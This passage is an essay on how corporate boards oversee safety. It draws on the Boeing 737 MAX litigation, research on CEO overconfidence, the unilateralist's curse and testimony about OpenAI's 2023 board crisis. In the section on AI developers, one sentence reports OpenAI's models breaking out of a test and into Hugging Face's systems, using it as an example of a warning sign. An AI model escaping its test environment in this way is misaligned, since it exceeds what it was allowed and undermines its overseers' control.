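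The case against Boeing's directors survived for much the same reasons. Airplane safety was as central to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell, and the records showed the same gaps. The court also treated the Lion Air crash as a red flag that the board had ignored, so the plaintiffs succeeded on both branches of the duty. The court cited public statements by David Calhoun, then the lead director, as evidence that the directors knew they had fallen short. He had described a faster response to the crash than the records supported. The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

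Under the two cases, a board must make a genuine attempt, though not necessarily a successful one, to learn about the danger most likely to destroy the company. It also must not ignore a danger it hears about.

### The settlement and the missing bolts

The directors settled two months after the ruling, and Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit* reported that the deal was not expected to include any admission of wrongdoing. The directors paid nothing. According to Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action* (2021), their insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, minus the plaintiffs' lawyers' fees. The law firm Lieff Cabraser, which represented the plaintiffs, calls this the largest cash settlement of a *Caremark* claim in Delaware. OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021) notes that eight of the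 13 directors would have left by January 2022. Boeing had already fired its chief executive, Muilenburg, in late 2019 and replaced him with Calhoun.

The settlement also set rules for the board and required Boeing to keep some changes it had already made. A permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, which the board had formed in August 2019, would oversee the design, manufacture and operation of Boeing's products. At least three directors had to know about aviation, engineering or product safety, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board. Boeing also had to appoint an ombudsperson for at least five years to hear employees' safety concerns. Under the terms reproduced in Ombuds Blog (2021), the ombudsperson would meet the safety committee at least once a year and could go to it directly at any time if management was not dealing with a problem.

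On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an exit the airline does not need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. Four months earlier, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, then closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody recorded the job, so nobody inspected it, according to *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents.

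Shareholders sued again and lost. Morgan Zurn, who had also handled the first case, described a very different board in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). Safety was on the agenda of every board meeting. The safety committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received reports on recent incidents, known risks and repairs to defective work, and its members met within a day of the blowout.

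| | Before the 2018 and 2019 crashes | Before the 2024 blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | Discussed at every meeting |
| Reports from management | Occasional, mostly favourable | Regular, including defects and missed targets |
| Result in the Delaware court | Claim allowed to proceed | Claim dismissed |

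The plaintiffs used 95 pages of their complaint to list what the board had been told, and argued that nearly all of it was a warning. Zurn called the warnings yellow flags at most. A red flag has to signal that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster, and it has to resemble the disaster that follows. Many of the warnings concerned ordinary business risks, such as inexperienced workers and late parts, which directors have wide freedom in handling. Others, such as debris left inside aircraft, had no link to the door plug. Zurn also worried that a ruling for the plaintiffs would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

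This seems legally right to me, but one detail in the opinion is troubling. Boeing's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 told directors that the FAA had sent the company letters of investigation and notices of formal action, but the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had told the directors what the notices were about. Prosecutors later stated in a proposed plea agreement with Boeing that the FAA had taken numerous actions since 2019 over the company's policy on removing parts. The bolts were left out because workers had removed parts without recording it. The NTSB called this problem "repetitive and systemic", and its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that it should have been evident to Boeing. The directors may therefore have been told about FAA notices concerning this problem without learning what the notices were about.

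The directors did know that some employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. Management reported in 2023 that two years of effort to fix this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn considered this a risk that managers were working on. A director who wasn't worried about a lawsuit might have considered it a reason to slow production. Management pushed back its production targets several times, but the firm limit came from the FAA, which after the blowout capped output at 38 MAX aircraft a month.

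The NTSB also found that Boeing's safety management system, which produced much of the committee's information, had been inadequate for two years before the accident and had not identified risks in advance. The reforms gave the board much more information, but most of it still came from managers who did not know what was happening on the factory floor.

This doesn't prove that the reforms were useless. The door plug was a manufacturing error and the crashes came from a flawed design, so the new committee may have prevented a different accident. The board also responded much faster in 2024 than in 2018. But advice to directors after the ruling shows how a board can mistake protection from liability for actual safety. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommends that boards assign responsibility for their most important risks, have a process for escalating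 problems, and record their own engagement, most of which Boeing's board had done by 2023, before the door plug failure.

### Women on boards and medical recalls

Researchers can't tell from a single company whether a different kind of board would have done better. They need to compare many companies making similar safety decisions, such as whether to recall a medical product. When a company learns of a defect in a heart stent or a drug, it must either wait or issue a recall, which is expensive and embarrassing.

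Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, examined 4,271 such recalls between 2002 and 2013. They compared each company's decisions over time as the share of women on its board changed, so permanent differences between companies, such as what they make, cannot explain the result.

For the most dangerous defects, boards with women announced recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards, according to Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. This was a 35% reduction, which implies that all-male boards took about 80 days. Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions* reports the same result by women's share of the board, where a 10% increase was associated with recalls 16 days faster.

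However, Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020) reported in a separate article, *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*, that serious recalls were faster only when a board had at least two women. A single woman made no difference. This fits the evidence on group discussion, since a lone dissenter finds it harder to speak up than someone with an ally. The threshold also means that the average results may depend on a fairly small number of boards.

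Companies with more women on the board also recalled more products with minor defects, which they could often have kept quiet about. INFORMS's *Better Gender Balance in the Boardroom Linked to More Responsive Recall Decisions* reports that Kaitlin Wowak, the lead author, takes this as a sign that these companies were less inclined to hide problems. They could also have had more minor defects, although that would not explain why they acted faster on serious ones.

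The study's main weakness is that companies do not add women to their boards at random. A company may add them while hiring a new chief executive, recovering from a scandal or improving its quality control, and any of these could speed up recalls. Comparing a company with itself over time does not rule out the effects of such simultaneous changes. The women were also newcomers at first, and a new director of either sex may be more willing to ask awkward questions. I think the study is decent evidence that who sits on a board can affect a safety decision, and weaker evidence that gender is the reason.

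### Independence and expertise

The record of Boeing's old board suggests two remedies that can conflict. Directors should be independent enough to say no to the chief executive, and they should understand the product well enough to know when to do so. But the people who understand an industry best have usually spent their careers in it, so they may share its assumptions, have friends in management, or hope to work in the industry again.

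Independence can also leave a board less informed, according to a mathematical model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira. In the model, the board both advises and monitors its chief executive. The chief executive gets better advice by telling directors more, but the same information helps them to interfere. If the board is too independent, the chief executive may prefer to tell it little, so a friendlier board could end up better informed. The model assumes that directors depend on the chief executive for what they know, as Boeing's directors did in 2018.

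Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas found supporting evidence in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). American rules introduced after the Enron scandal forced many companies to appoint more outside directors, which makes cause and effect easier to separate than in most studies of boards. After the change, performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened at companies that were hard to learn about. The study measured profits and share prices, so it is only indirect evidence about safety, but a company whose main product is hard even for its own engineers to understand is surely hard for outside directors to learn about.

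Having more experts on a board may also add risk. In *When Experts Become Liabilities* (2016), John Almandoz and András Tilcsik studied American community banks. Among banks that were growing fast or otherwise faced a lot of uncertainty, those with a higher share of bankers on their boards were more likely to fail. Almandoz and Tilcsik suggested that experts can be overconfident, slow to drop familiar ways of thinking, and too ready to defer to one another. Riskier banks may also have sought out more bankers as directors, so the link may not be wholly causal.

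A lack of expertise does not make a board safer. Boeing's board in 2018 had plenty of directors from other industries, and they missed the danger too. The evidence favours a mixture, with enough experts to follow a technical argument and enough outsiders to ask why everyone in the industry accepts a particular risk. Zhu's finding that boards polarised less when the minority had relevant expertise also supports this.

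Either kind of director still needs a source of information that management does not control. Boeing's ombudsperson was meant to be one, which perhaps made the post the most promising of the reforms. But according to Lieff Cabraser, the ombudsperson reported to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, a member of management.

### What carries over to AI developers

At an AI developer, as at Boeing, a board that hears about safety only when the chief executive chooses to raise it depends on that person's judgment, however independent its members are. OpenAI and Anthropic have more formal oversight than Boeing had in 2018, so Boeing in 2023 is a more useful comparison for them. Their directors could receive regular reports and still miss a danger because a summary left out a crucial detail or because management had not noticed the danger either.

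Boeing's first crash also resembles an AI incident that does limited harm but shows that something is wrong with the product. Nobody died when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, and a board could have accepted that the problem was specific to one test. Boeing's directors accepted a similar assurance and postponed their own investigation. A director who wants to avoid their mistake should commission an inquiry before knowing whether the incident was a fluke, because a second one may happen before that is clear.

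The law will probably help less. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their directors owe the duty of oversight, and a board with no system for monitoring dangerous models would be vulnerable to a claim under *Marchand*. But the people a model harms cannot bring such a claim, because it belongs to the company and its shareholders. Courts also give directors far more freedom over business risks than over breaches of the law. AI developers have far fewer detailed safety rules to follow than aviation companies do, and many of their most important limits are in safety frameworks that they wrote themselves and can rewrite. A director who ignored evidence that the company was hiding a legally reportable incident would be much more exposed to liability than one who voted to release a risky model after careful discussion.

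Airline manufacturers' boards also have better evidence about safety than AI developers' boards do. Airliners make millions of flights, engineers know most of the ways they fail, and the NTSB can examine a recovered door plug and determine that four bolts were missing. No comparable body routinely investigates AI incidents, and the developer often knows more about what happened than anyone who might check its account. A model can also behave well in every test but differently after release.

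The trade-off between independence and expertise is also harsher in AI. The field is young, and many of the people who can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous have worked for a developer, own shares in one or have close colleagues there. One way round this is to appoint university researchers such as Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, but the company still sets the terms on which they see its models. At Boeing, outsiders at least checked the product too, since airlines flew its planes and a regulator inspected its factories. Even so, Boeing's safety committee did not learn about the missing bolts until the door plug had come off.

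## What has been measured about overconfident and narcissistic chief executives

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's directors accepted their chief executive's assurance that the plane was safe. A board that does this relies on one person to judge risk well and to be no more confident than the evidence allows. Researchers have been trying to measure these qualities in chief executives for more than twenty years. Chief executives rarely agree to take a personality test, so most studies score them using evidence such as their trades in company shares, their interviews and their appearances in annual reports.

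### Options held too long

*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) introduced the best-known measure of overconfidence, which is based on when chief executives use their stock options. These options let an executive buy the company's shares at a fixed price for up to ten years. If the fixed price is $100 and the shares reach $140, the executive can buy at $100, sell at $140 and keep the difference. An ordinary investor might wait for more, but a chief executive's pay, reputation and savings already depend on the company, so a prudent one should sell fairly early and put the money elsewhere. One who waits until the option's final year is presumably convinced that the shares will keep rising.

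Malmendier and Tate called chief executives who held their options this long "Longholders". Their data covered 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, and 85 of the 661 chief executives were Longholders. For the typical option held that long, the shares had more than tripled in price, so it was well worth exercising.

Malmendier and Tate tested several other possible causes of late exercise. Executives with good inside information should have profited by waiting, but those who held on to valuable options beat the stock market only 46% of the time. Laziness doesn't explain it well either, since more than two-thirds of the Longholders had made other trades in their portfolios during the two years before the option's last year. A taste for risk is harder to rule out. Malmendier and Tate argued that risk-lovers would not behave as Longholders do when their companies need money, but this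 argument relies on their theory of how risk-lovers would raise it.

The measure is also imprecise. In a later review, *Behavioral CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2015) labelled executives using two databases that should have produced identical labels, but the correlation between the two sets was only 0.56. The label covered about 20% of chief executives in the older data and about 40% in the newer data. Between the two periods, companies began granting far more options, which gave executives more chances to hold one too long.

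*What is CEO overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2022) compared the longholder label with detailed assessments of executives' personalities. Longholders had several characteristics of overconfident people, but also characteristics of people with lower ability. Some of the bad decisions that researchers blame on overconfidence may therefore come from a lack of ability.

### Forecasts with odds attached

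A more direct method is to ask executives for predictions and see how they turn out. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of quarterly surveys, mostly of chief financial officers. In each survey, respondents predicted the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also gave a low figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that the real return would be lower, and a high figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that it would be higher.

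The actual market return fell within the executives' forecast ranges 36% of the time, and only 59% even in the calmest quarters. It would have done so 80% of the time if they had judged their own uncertainty well. Their average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. Based on how much past returns had varied, a realistic range would have been about 42 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a wider one. Those who were too sure about the market also gave overly narrow forecasts for their own companies' projects.

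Forecasting too narrow a range of outcomes is a different fault from optimism. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs' central forecasts were about right on average, but their ranges were far too narrow. The executives widened their ranges after a miss, but not by enough. In a safety decision, this fault could do more damage than optimism, because the worst outcomes may lie outside the range the leader has considered.

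Only 5% to 8% of the people invited to the surveys usually responded, and most were finance chiefs, although Ben-David and colleagues cite a Japanese study that found similar overconfidence among chief executives. The 13,300 forecasts also amount to fewer than 13,300 independent tests, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was predicting the same market. The decade also included a financial crisis. The narrow ranges are stronger evidence of overconfidence than the 36% figure because they depend less on what the market did in those ten years.

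### Photographs, pronouns and pay

In *It's All about Me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) created the standard index of narcissism for a study of 111 chief executives in computer hardware and software. They scored each executive on the prominence of their photograph in the annual report and their name in press releases, their use of words such as "I" and "me" in interviews, and their pay relative to the second-highest earner. According to a summary by AMA, an American management association, they then compared the scores with what the companies did in later years.

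Each component of the index can have an explanation other than narcissism. A designer may choose the photograph, a board sets the pay, and a founder may appear in press releases because journalists want to hear from them. Combining the components helps only if their errors are unrelated, and fame could inflate most of them at once.

Hill, Kern and White (2014), in *Are we overconfident in executive overconfidence research?*, tested whether seven published measures of overconfidence agreed with one another, using the chief executives of 94 large companies. Only six of the 21 pairs of measures had a statistically significant correlation. Personal language in letters to shareholders and pay relative to the next executive did not correlate with any other measure. Both resemble parts of the narcissism index, but overconfidence and narcissism are different traits, so the study did not test the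 index directly.

All six correlations were among the same four measures: good recent returns for shareholders, favourable press coverage, heavy investment, and valuable options that the executive had not exercised. A thriving company could produce all four under a chief executive of any temperament. Hill and colleagues also asked other academics to sort the seven measures, and those academics accepted none as sufficient.

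### What high scorers do

In Malmendier and Tate's theory of investment, a sensible executive stops investing when the last dollar spent brings back exactly a dollar. Executives who overestimate returns by 25% keep investing until the last dollar brings back only 80 cents, because they expect it to bring back a dollar (0.80 × 1.25 = 1). But overconfident executives also think the market undervalues their company, so they dislike selling new shares to pay for a project. As a result, they overinvest when the company has cash and hold back when it doesn't.

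The data fitted this prediction. Longholders' investment followed their companies' cash flow more closely than other executives' did, most clearly at companies that depended on selling shares. The 2015 review found the same pattern in data up to 2012, though only with one of its two databases. In the model, the only restraint on overconfident leaders is their reluctance to sell shares they think are underpriced. If the theory is right, overconfident leaders of AI companies would lack that restraint when investors are as enthusiastic as they are.

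The clearest numbers are on acquisitions. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), Malmendier and Tate found that Longholders made at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in the data, compared with 11% for other chief executives, a 65% increase in the odds. The difference remained when they compared chief executives of the same company, so differences between companies don't fully explain it. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, one chief executive never held an option to its last year and made no acquisitions in four years, while his successor held some and made four acquisitions in eleven years. Investors also reacted worse to Longholders' deals. The buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% for other executives' deals.

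Chief executives who scored higher for narcissism also made more and larger acquisitions and changed strategy more often. Their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses, but Chatterjee and Hambrick found that on average they performed no better or worse than other companies. That average may reassure a shareholder who owns many companies, because one company's win can make up for another's loss. But one AI developer's good year does not help people harmed by a disaster that another developer's model causes, so the average should not reassure anyone worried about dangerous products.

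In *See You in Court*, O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman (2018) linked chief executives' narcissism to their companies' legal troubles. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), they promised not to identify any person or company when they collected personality assessments, and found that narcissism correlated with lawsuits in which damages could exceed 10% of the company's assets. A lawsuit is only a rough sign of harm, since it can be over a patent or a contract.

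*Me, Myself, and I* (Kashmiri, Nicol and Arora, 2017) studied 395 listed American companies from 2006 to 2010. Those with more narcissistic chief executives launched more new products, and a larger share of those products were radically new. These companies were also more likely to suffer a product-harm crisis, in which a product turns out to be defective or dangerous. Companies that launch more products have more chances to launch a bad one, so the finding doesn't show that each launch was more careless. The paper attributes part of the effect to how aggressively these companies competed. Personality and competition are therefore hard to treat as rival explanations of a rushed release, because a narcissistic leader may respond more strongly to the same competitor. The link to crises was weaker at companies with a powerful marketing department, which kept more attention on customers.

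### Pay and power

Gilroy (2015) explains in *Throwing caution to the wind* that boards sometimes grant chief executives options to encourage risk-taking, because they assume that someone with a job and a reputation to lose will be too cautious. Options are a flawed remedy because their value rises with the share price but cannot fall below zero.

Suppose a chief executive has an option to buy a share at $100 and must choose between two plans. The careful plan will bring the share price to $110. The risky plan has an even chance of bringing it to $150 or $60, an average of $105, so shareholders should prefer the careful plan. But the executive's option would be worth $10 under the careful plan and an average of $25 under the risky one, because the executive can let it expire if the price falls to $60.

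*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that the larger the share of a chief executive's pay that came in options, the more likely the company was to have a product recall, and the more recalls it had. This makes it hard to explain such failures by the chief executive's character alone, because the board chose the pay.

The link between option pay and recalls was weaker for founders and long-serving executives. Founders often own many ordinary shares, which do lose value when something goes wrong, and this may be why options influence them less. The result does not show that founders run safer companies, since they could take plenty of risks for other reasons.

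How much a leader's temperament matters also depends on whether anyone can overrule the leader. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, treated chief executives as powerful if they held several top titles, had founded the company, or were the only insider on the board. Share returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, as one would expect if colleagues normally moderate a leader's best and worst ideas. A company under one person's control could therefore be unusually careful or unusually reckless, depending on the person.

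Narcissistic chief executives may also learn less from their board's experience. A study of 300 large American companies, described in INSEAD Knowledge, found that highly narcissistic chief executives tended to copy strategies from companies where they had worked. They were less influenced by what their fellow directors had seen elsewhere, and sometimes seemed to do the opposite of what those directors had seen.

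### The case for overconfident leaders

Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation between 1993 and 2003. They also obtained more patents, and more citations of those patents, from a given amount of research spending. An earlier version of the paper reports that this advantage existed only in innovative industries, and that overconfidence was not associated with lower sales, profitability or market value. AI is a highly innovative industry, so its investors have some reason to want overconfident leaders.

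Malmendier and Tate's review describes further evidence that moderate optimism is best for a company. Boards were more likely to force out chief executives with very low or very high optimism than those in between. One explanation is that most managers are more cautious than their shareholders would like, and a little overconfidence corrects this. *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Narcissism* (Kraft, 2022) similarly proposes that narcissistic leaders may help their companies by making them more innovative.

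Overconfidence could also benefit safety, because a leader who is very sure of their own judgment might hold back a model when investors and staff are pressing for release. None of these studies tested for that, and they mostly measured benefits to the company. The level of overconfidence that is best for shareholders could be far too high for everyone else, particularly in an industry where most of the people who would suffer from a mistake are not its owners.

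### How confident people reach the top

AI developers may have more overconfident leaders than other companies, even if no board wanted one. People who think a venture will probably fail, or is too dangerous, are less likely to start it, so founders tend to be people who rate the risk low. They could be right, but founders as a group will include more than their share of people who have underestimated the risk.

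Promotion can have a similar effect, according to a theory by Goel and Thakor that Ben-David and colleagues describe. In a simple example, ten managers compete for the top job. Nine are cautious and always deliver 5% growth. The tenth takes large risks and has an even chance of delivering 20% growth or a 10% loss, which also averages 5%. The risk-taker gets the job half the time and is fired the other half. Risk-takers are therefore one in ten of the candidates but get half of the top jobs, even though their average growth is no higher.

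The survivors then look like proof that boldness works. "We see the 10% of narcissists that succeeded and call them visionaries," the Stanford professor Charles O'Reilly told Savchuk (2019), adding that nobody looks at the other 90%. His percentages are probably a figure of speech, but the problem is real. The leader of a successful AI developer has a record of successful bets, but nobody can tell from that record how many equally confident people made similar bets and lost.

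### The unilateralist's curse

Selection also operates between companies. If several developers could each release the same kind of dangerous model, it takes only one to release it, and that will tend to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse and showed that it arises even if everyone involved cares only about the common good, so it does not require greed or an unusual personality. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

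The effect is large even when each developer is fairly reliable. Suppose a model is unsafe and each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 41%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers.

| Developers | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 5% of the time | Each wrong 2% of the time |
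|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 18% |

An overconfident leader makes this worse, but perhaps by less than one might think. If one of the five developers has a 30% chance of error and the others stay at 10%, the chance that at least one errs rises from 41% to 54%. Changing how many have to agree makes a much bigger difference. If a release needed three of the original five to judge the model safe, the chance of a mistaken release would be under 1%, even with the same people and the same temperaments.

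Real developers use similar tests and hire from the same small field, so their errors are not independent. The true figure should therefore be between 10% and 41%. But one company's mistake could make another release more likely, since OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that each party give weight to what the others think before acting alone. A developer that finds itself the only one to consider a model safe should ask what the others have noticed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay, objects that the majority can be wrong too, and that much progress has come from people who went ahead without permission. It also points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new product. It is less persuasive for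 a model that could do severe and irreversible harm, because a mistake may kill people, while waiting only delays the benefits by some months.

The curse also makes it harder for a cautious company to protect the public by itself, because a dangerous kind of model stays off the market only if every developer decides not to release it.

### Scoring the leaders of AI developers

None of the studies described here reports a score for the head of a frontier AI developer. The company data behind the main findings on options, acquisitions, innovation and product harm end in 2012 or earlier, before OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI existed. Even now, the option measure would be awkward to apply to Anthropic and xAI. Both companies are less than ten years old, so nobody could have held a ten-year option from either until its final year.

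Interviews are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of a leader's overconfidence or narcissism. Hill and colleagues' results suggest that personal language is a poor indicator of overconfidence. Chatterjee and Hambrick used pronouns as only one part of an index, to compare many executives in the same industry, and one person's pronoun count can't be interpreted without such a comparison. A founder who says "I decided" may be describing how the company works. Leaders also give interviews for a purpose, such as attracting investors or recruits, and they often prepare with communications staff.

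Malmendier and Tate's press-based measure counts how often articles call an executive "confident" or "optimistic" rather than "cautious" or "conservative". It could score the head of an AI developer as cautious for warning that the technology might be catastrophic, even if that person is far too sure that their own company will handle it well. Someone reading the interviews after a disaster would be prone to see too much overconfidence, because knowing the outcome makes earlier confidence sound like arrogance.

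A dated record of a leader's predictions would be better evidence of overconfidence. Malmendier and Tate's review describes a method by Otto, who measured overconfidence by how often a company's earnings forecasts turned out too high. The same method could work for a leader's forecasts of when a safeguard will be ready, how a model will do in a safety test, or how likely an incident is. Many such forecasts would be needed to separate overconfidence from bad luck.

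## OpenAI's dismissal and return of its chief executive in 2023

The evidence about Sam Altman is better than interviews, because several people who worked closely with him have described his conduct under oath. They testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, brought against the company in 2024. Musk claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Lawyers questioned the main witnesses in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in the spring of 2026. The lawsuit brought out emails, text messages and testimony about how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although the jury did not have to decide whether the board had been right to do so.

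This evidence is most reliable where people with opposing interests agree. Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and GeekWire, whose reporter read more than 200 of the documents, notes that his side selected them to support his claims. Several witnesses also had interests of their own. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, now runs another AI company. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, still held a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

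### Six directors and a memo

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company, including its commercial arm. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in that arm but had no seat on the board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it was supposed to resist pressure from investors. But according to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that it relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed.

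By November the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. If Altman and Brockman voted to keep Altman, a majority to dismiss him would require all four other members.

In sworn testimony from October 2025, available online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal. He said he had waited because removal was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession, for reasons Sutskever could no longer remember. The timing of the dismissal therefore seems to have depended on who happened to be on the board as well as on anything Altman did that autumn.

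Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that, according to Toner's testimony, the directors' decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns. After some discussion, one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in an email designed to disappear. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". A second memo criticised Brockman.

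Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, with whom Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). She was also the source of many of the memo's stories, including some she had only heard from others. The passage about why Altman had left an earlier job was Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to several other people whose experiences he described, and told the lawyers that doing so had not occurred to him. By 2025 he had concluded that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

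The directors' central complaint had better support than these passages suggest. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was at times deceptive with her. McCauley said that senior leaders' concerns had reached the board, and that other people at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty. But the directors judged Altman largely on material from one of his subordinates, so even their case against management depended on what a manager chose to show them.

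### What the board heard about ChatGPT and safety reviews

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, recalled that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about it. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her testimony on this point matches that of directors without such ties.

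Altman described ChatGPT's release as a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he probably had not emailed the directors about this launch. The underlying model had already been available to software developers for more than eight months, so the launch probably added little danger that the board could have prevented. Few people at OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be. Still, a board that relies on the chief executive to decide which releases are important will only find out about a misjudgment afterwards.

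Toner was not surprised by the Twitter episode, because she was used to the board knowing little. According to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Her testimony fits Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, but it would have looked the same to her if Altman had forgotten to mention a product that nobody expected to matter.

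The allegations about safety reviews are more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter account of the affair, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. If this account is right, the directors lacked information about a safety procedure and also believed something false about it.

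In a later dispute, over the 2023 model GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether their colleague Jason Kwon thought the model needed a committee review. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the committee or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. The directors had acted on the memo without establishing what happened, though Murati's account may have been right.

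Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The space shuttle's successful flights before the Challenger disaster support his point, because they did not show that the shuttle was safe.

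OpenAI was under commercial pressure during this period. Murati testified that the goal people mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees they had to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. This would give any company a reason to release products quickly, but it does not explain why the directors heard so little, because nothing suggests they would have blocked ChatGPT if Altman had told them about it.

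### From the vote to Altman's return

The four directors voted to dismiss Altman on Thursday 16 November 2023. That evening they told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday, Pacific time, they informed Altman and published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati had warned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The directors also removed Brockman from the board.

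By that night Brockman, head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had resigned from the company. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

The directors gave almost nobody a fuller explanation. Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence, pressed them for one and said she wanted Altman to stay. Field concludes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the documents Murati produced mostly confuse her own story. Supplying the evidence and wanting Altman to stay are not strictly contradictory, because a person can think a leader is deceptive and also think that sacking him this way will wreck the company. But the directors had chosen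 Murati as his successor without making sure she would defend their decision.

At one meeting, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine her being right in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

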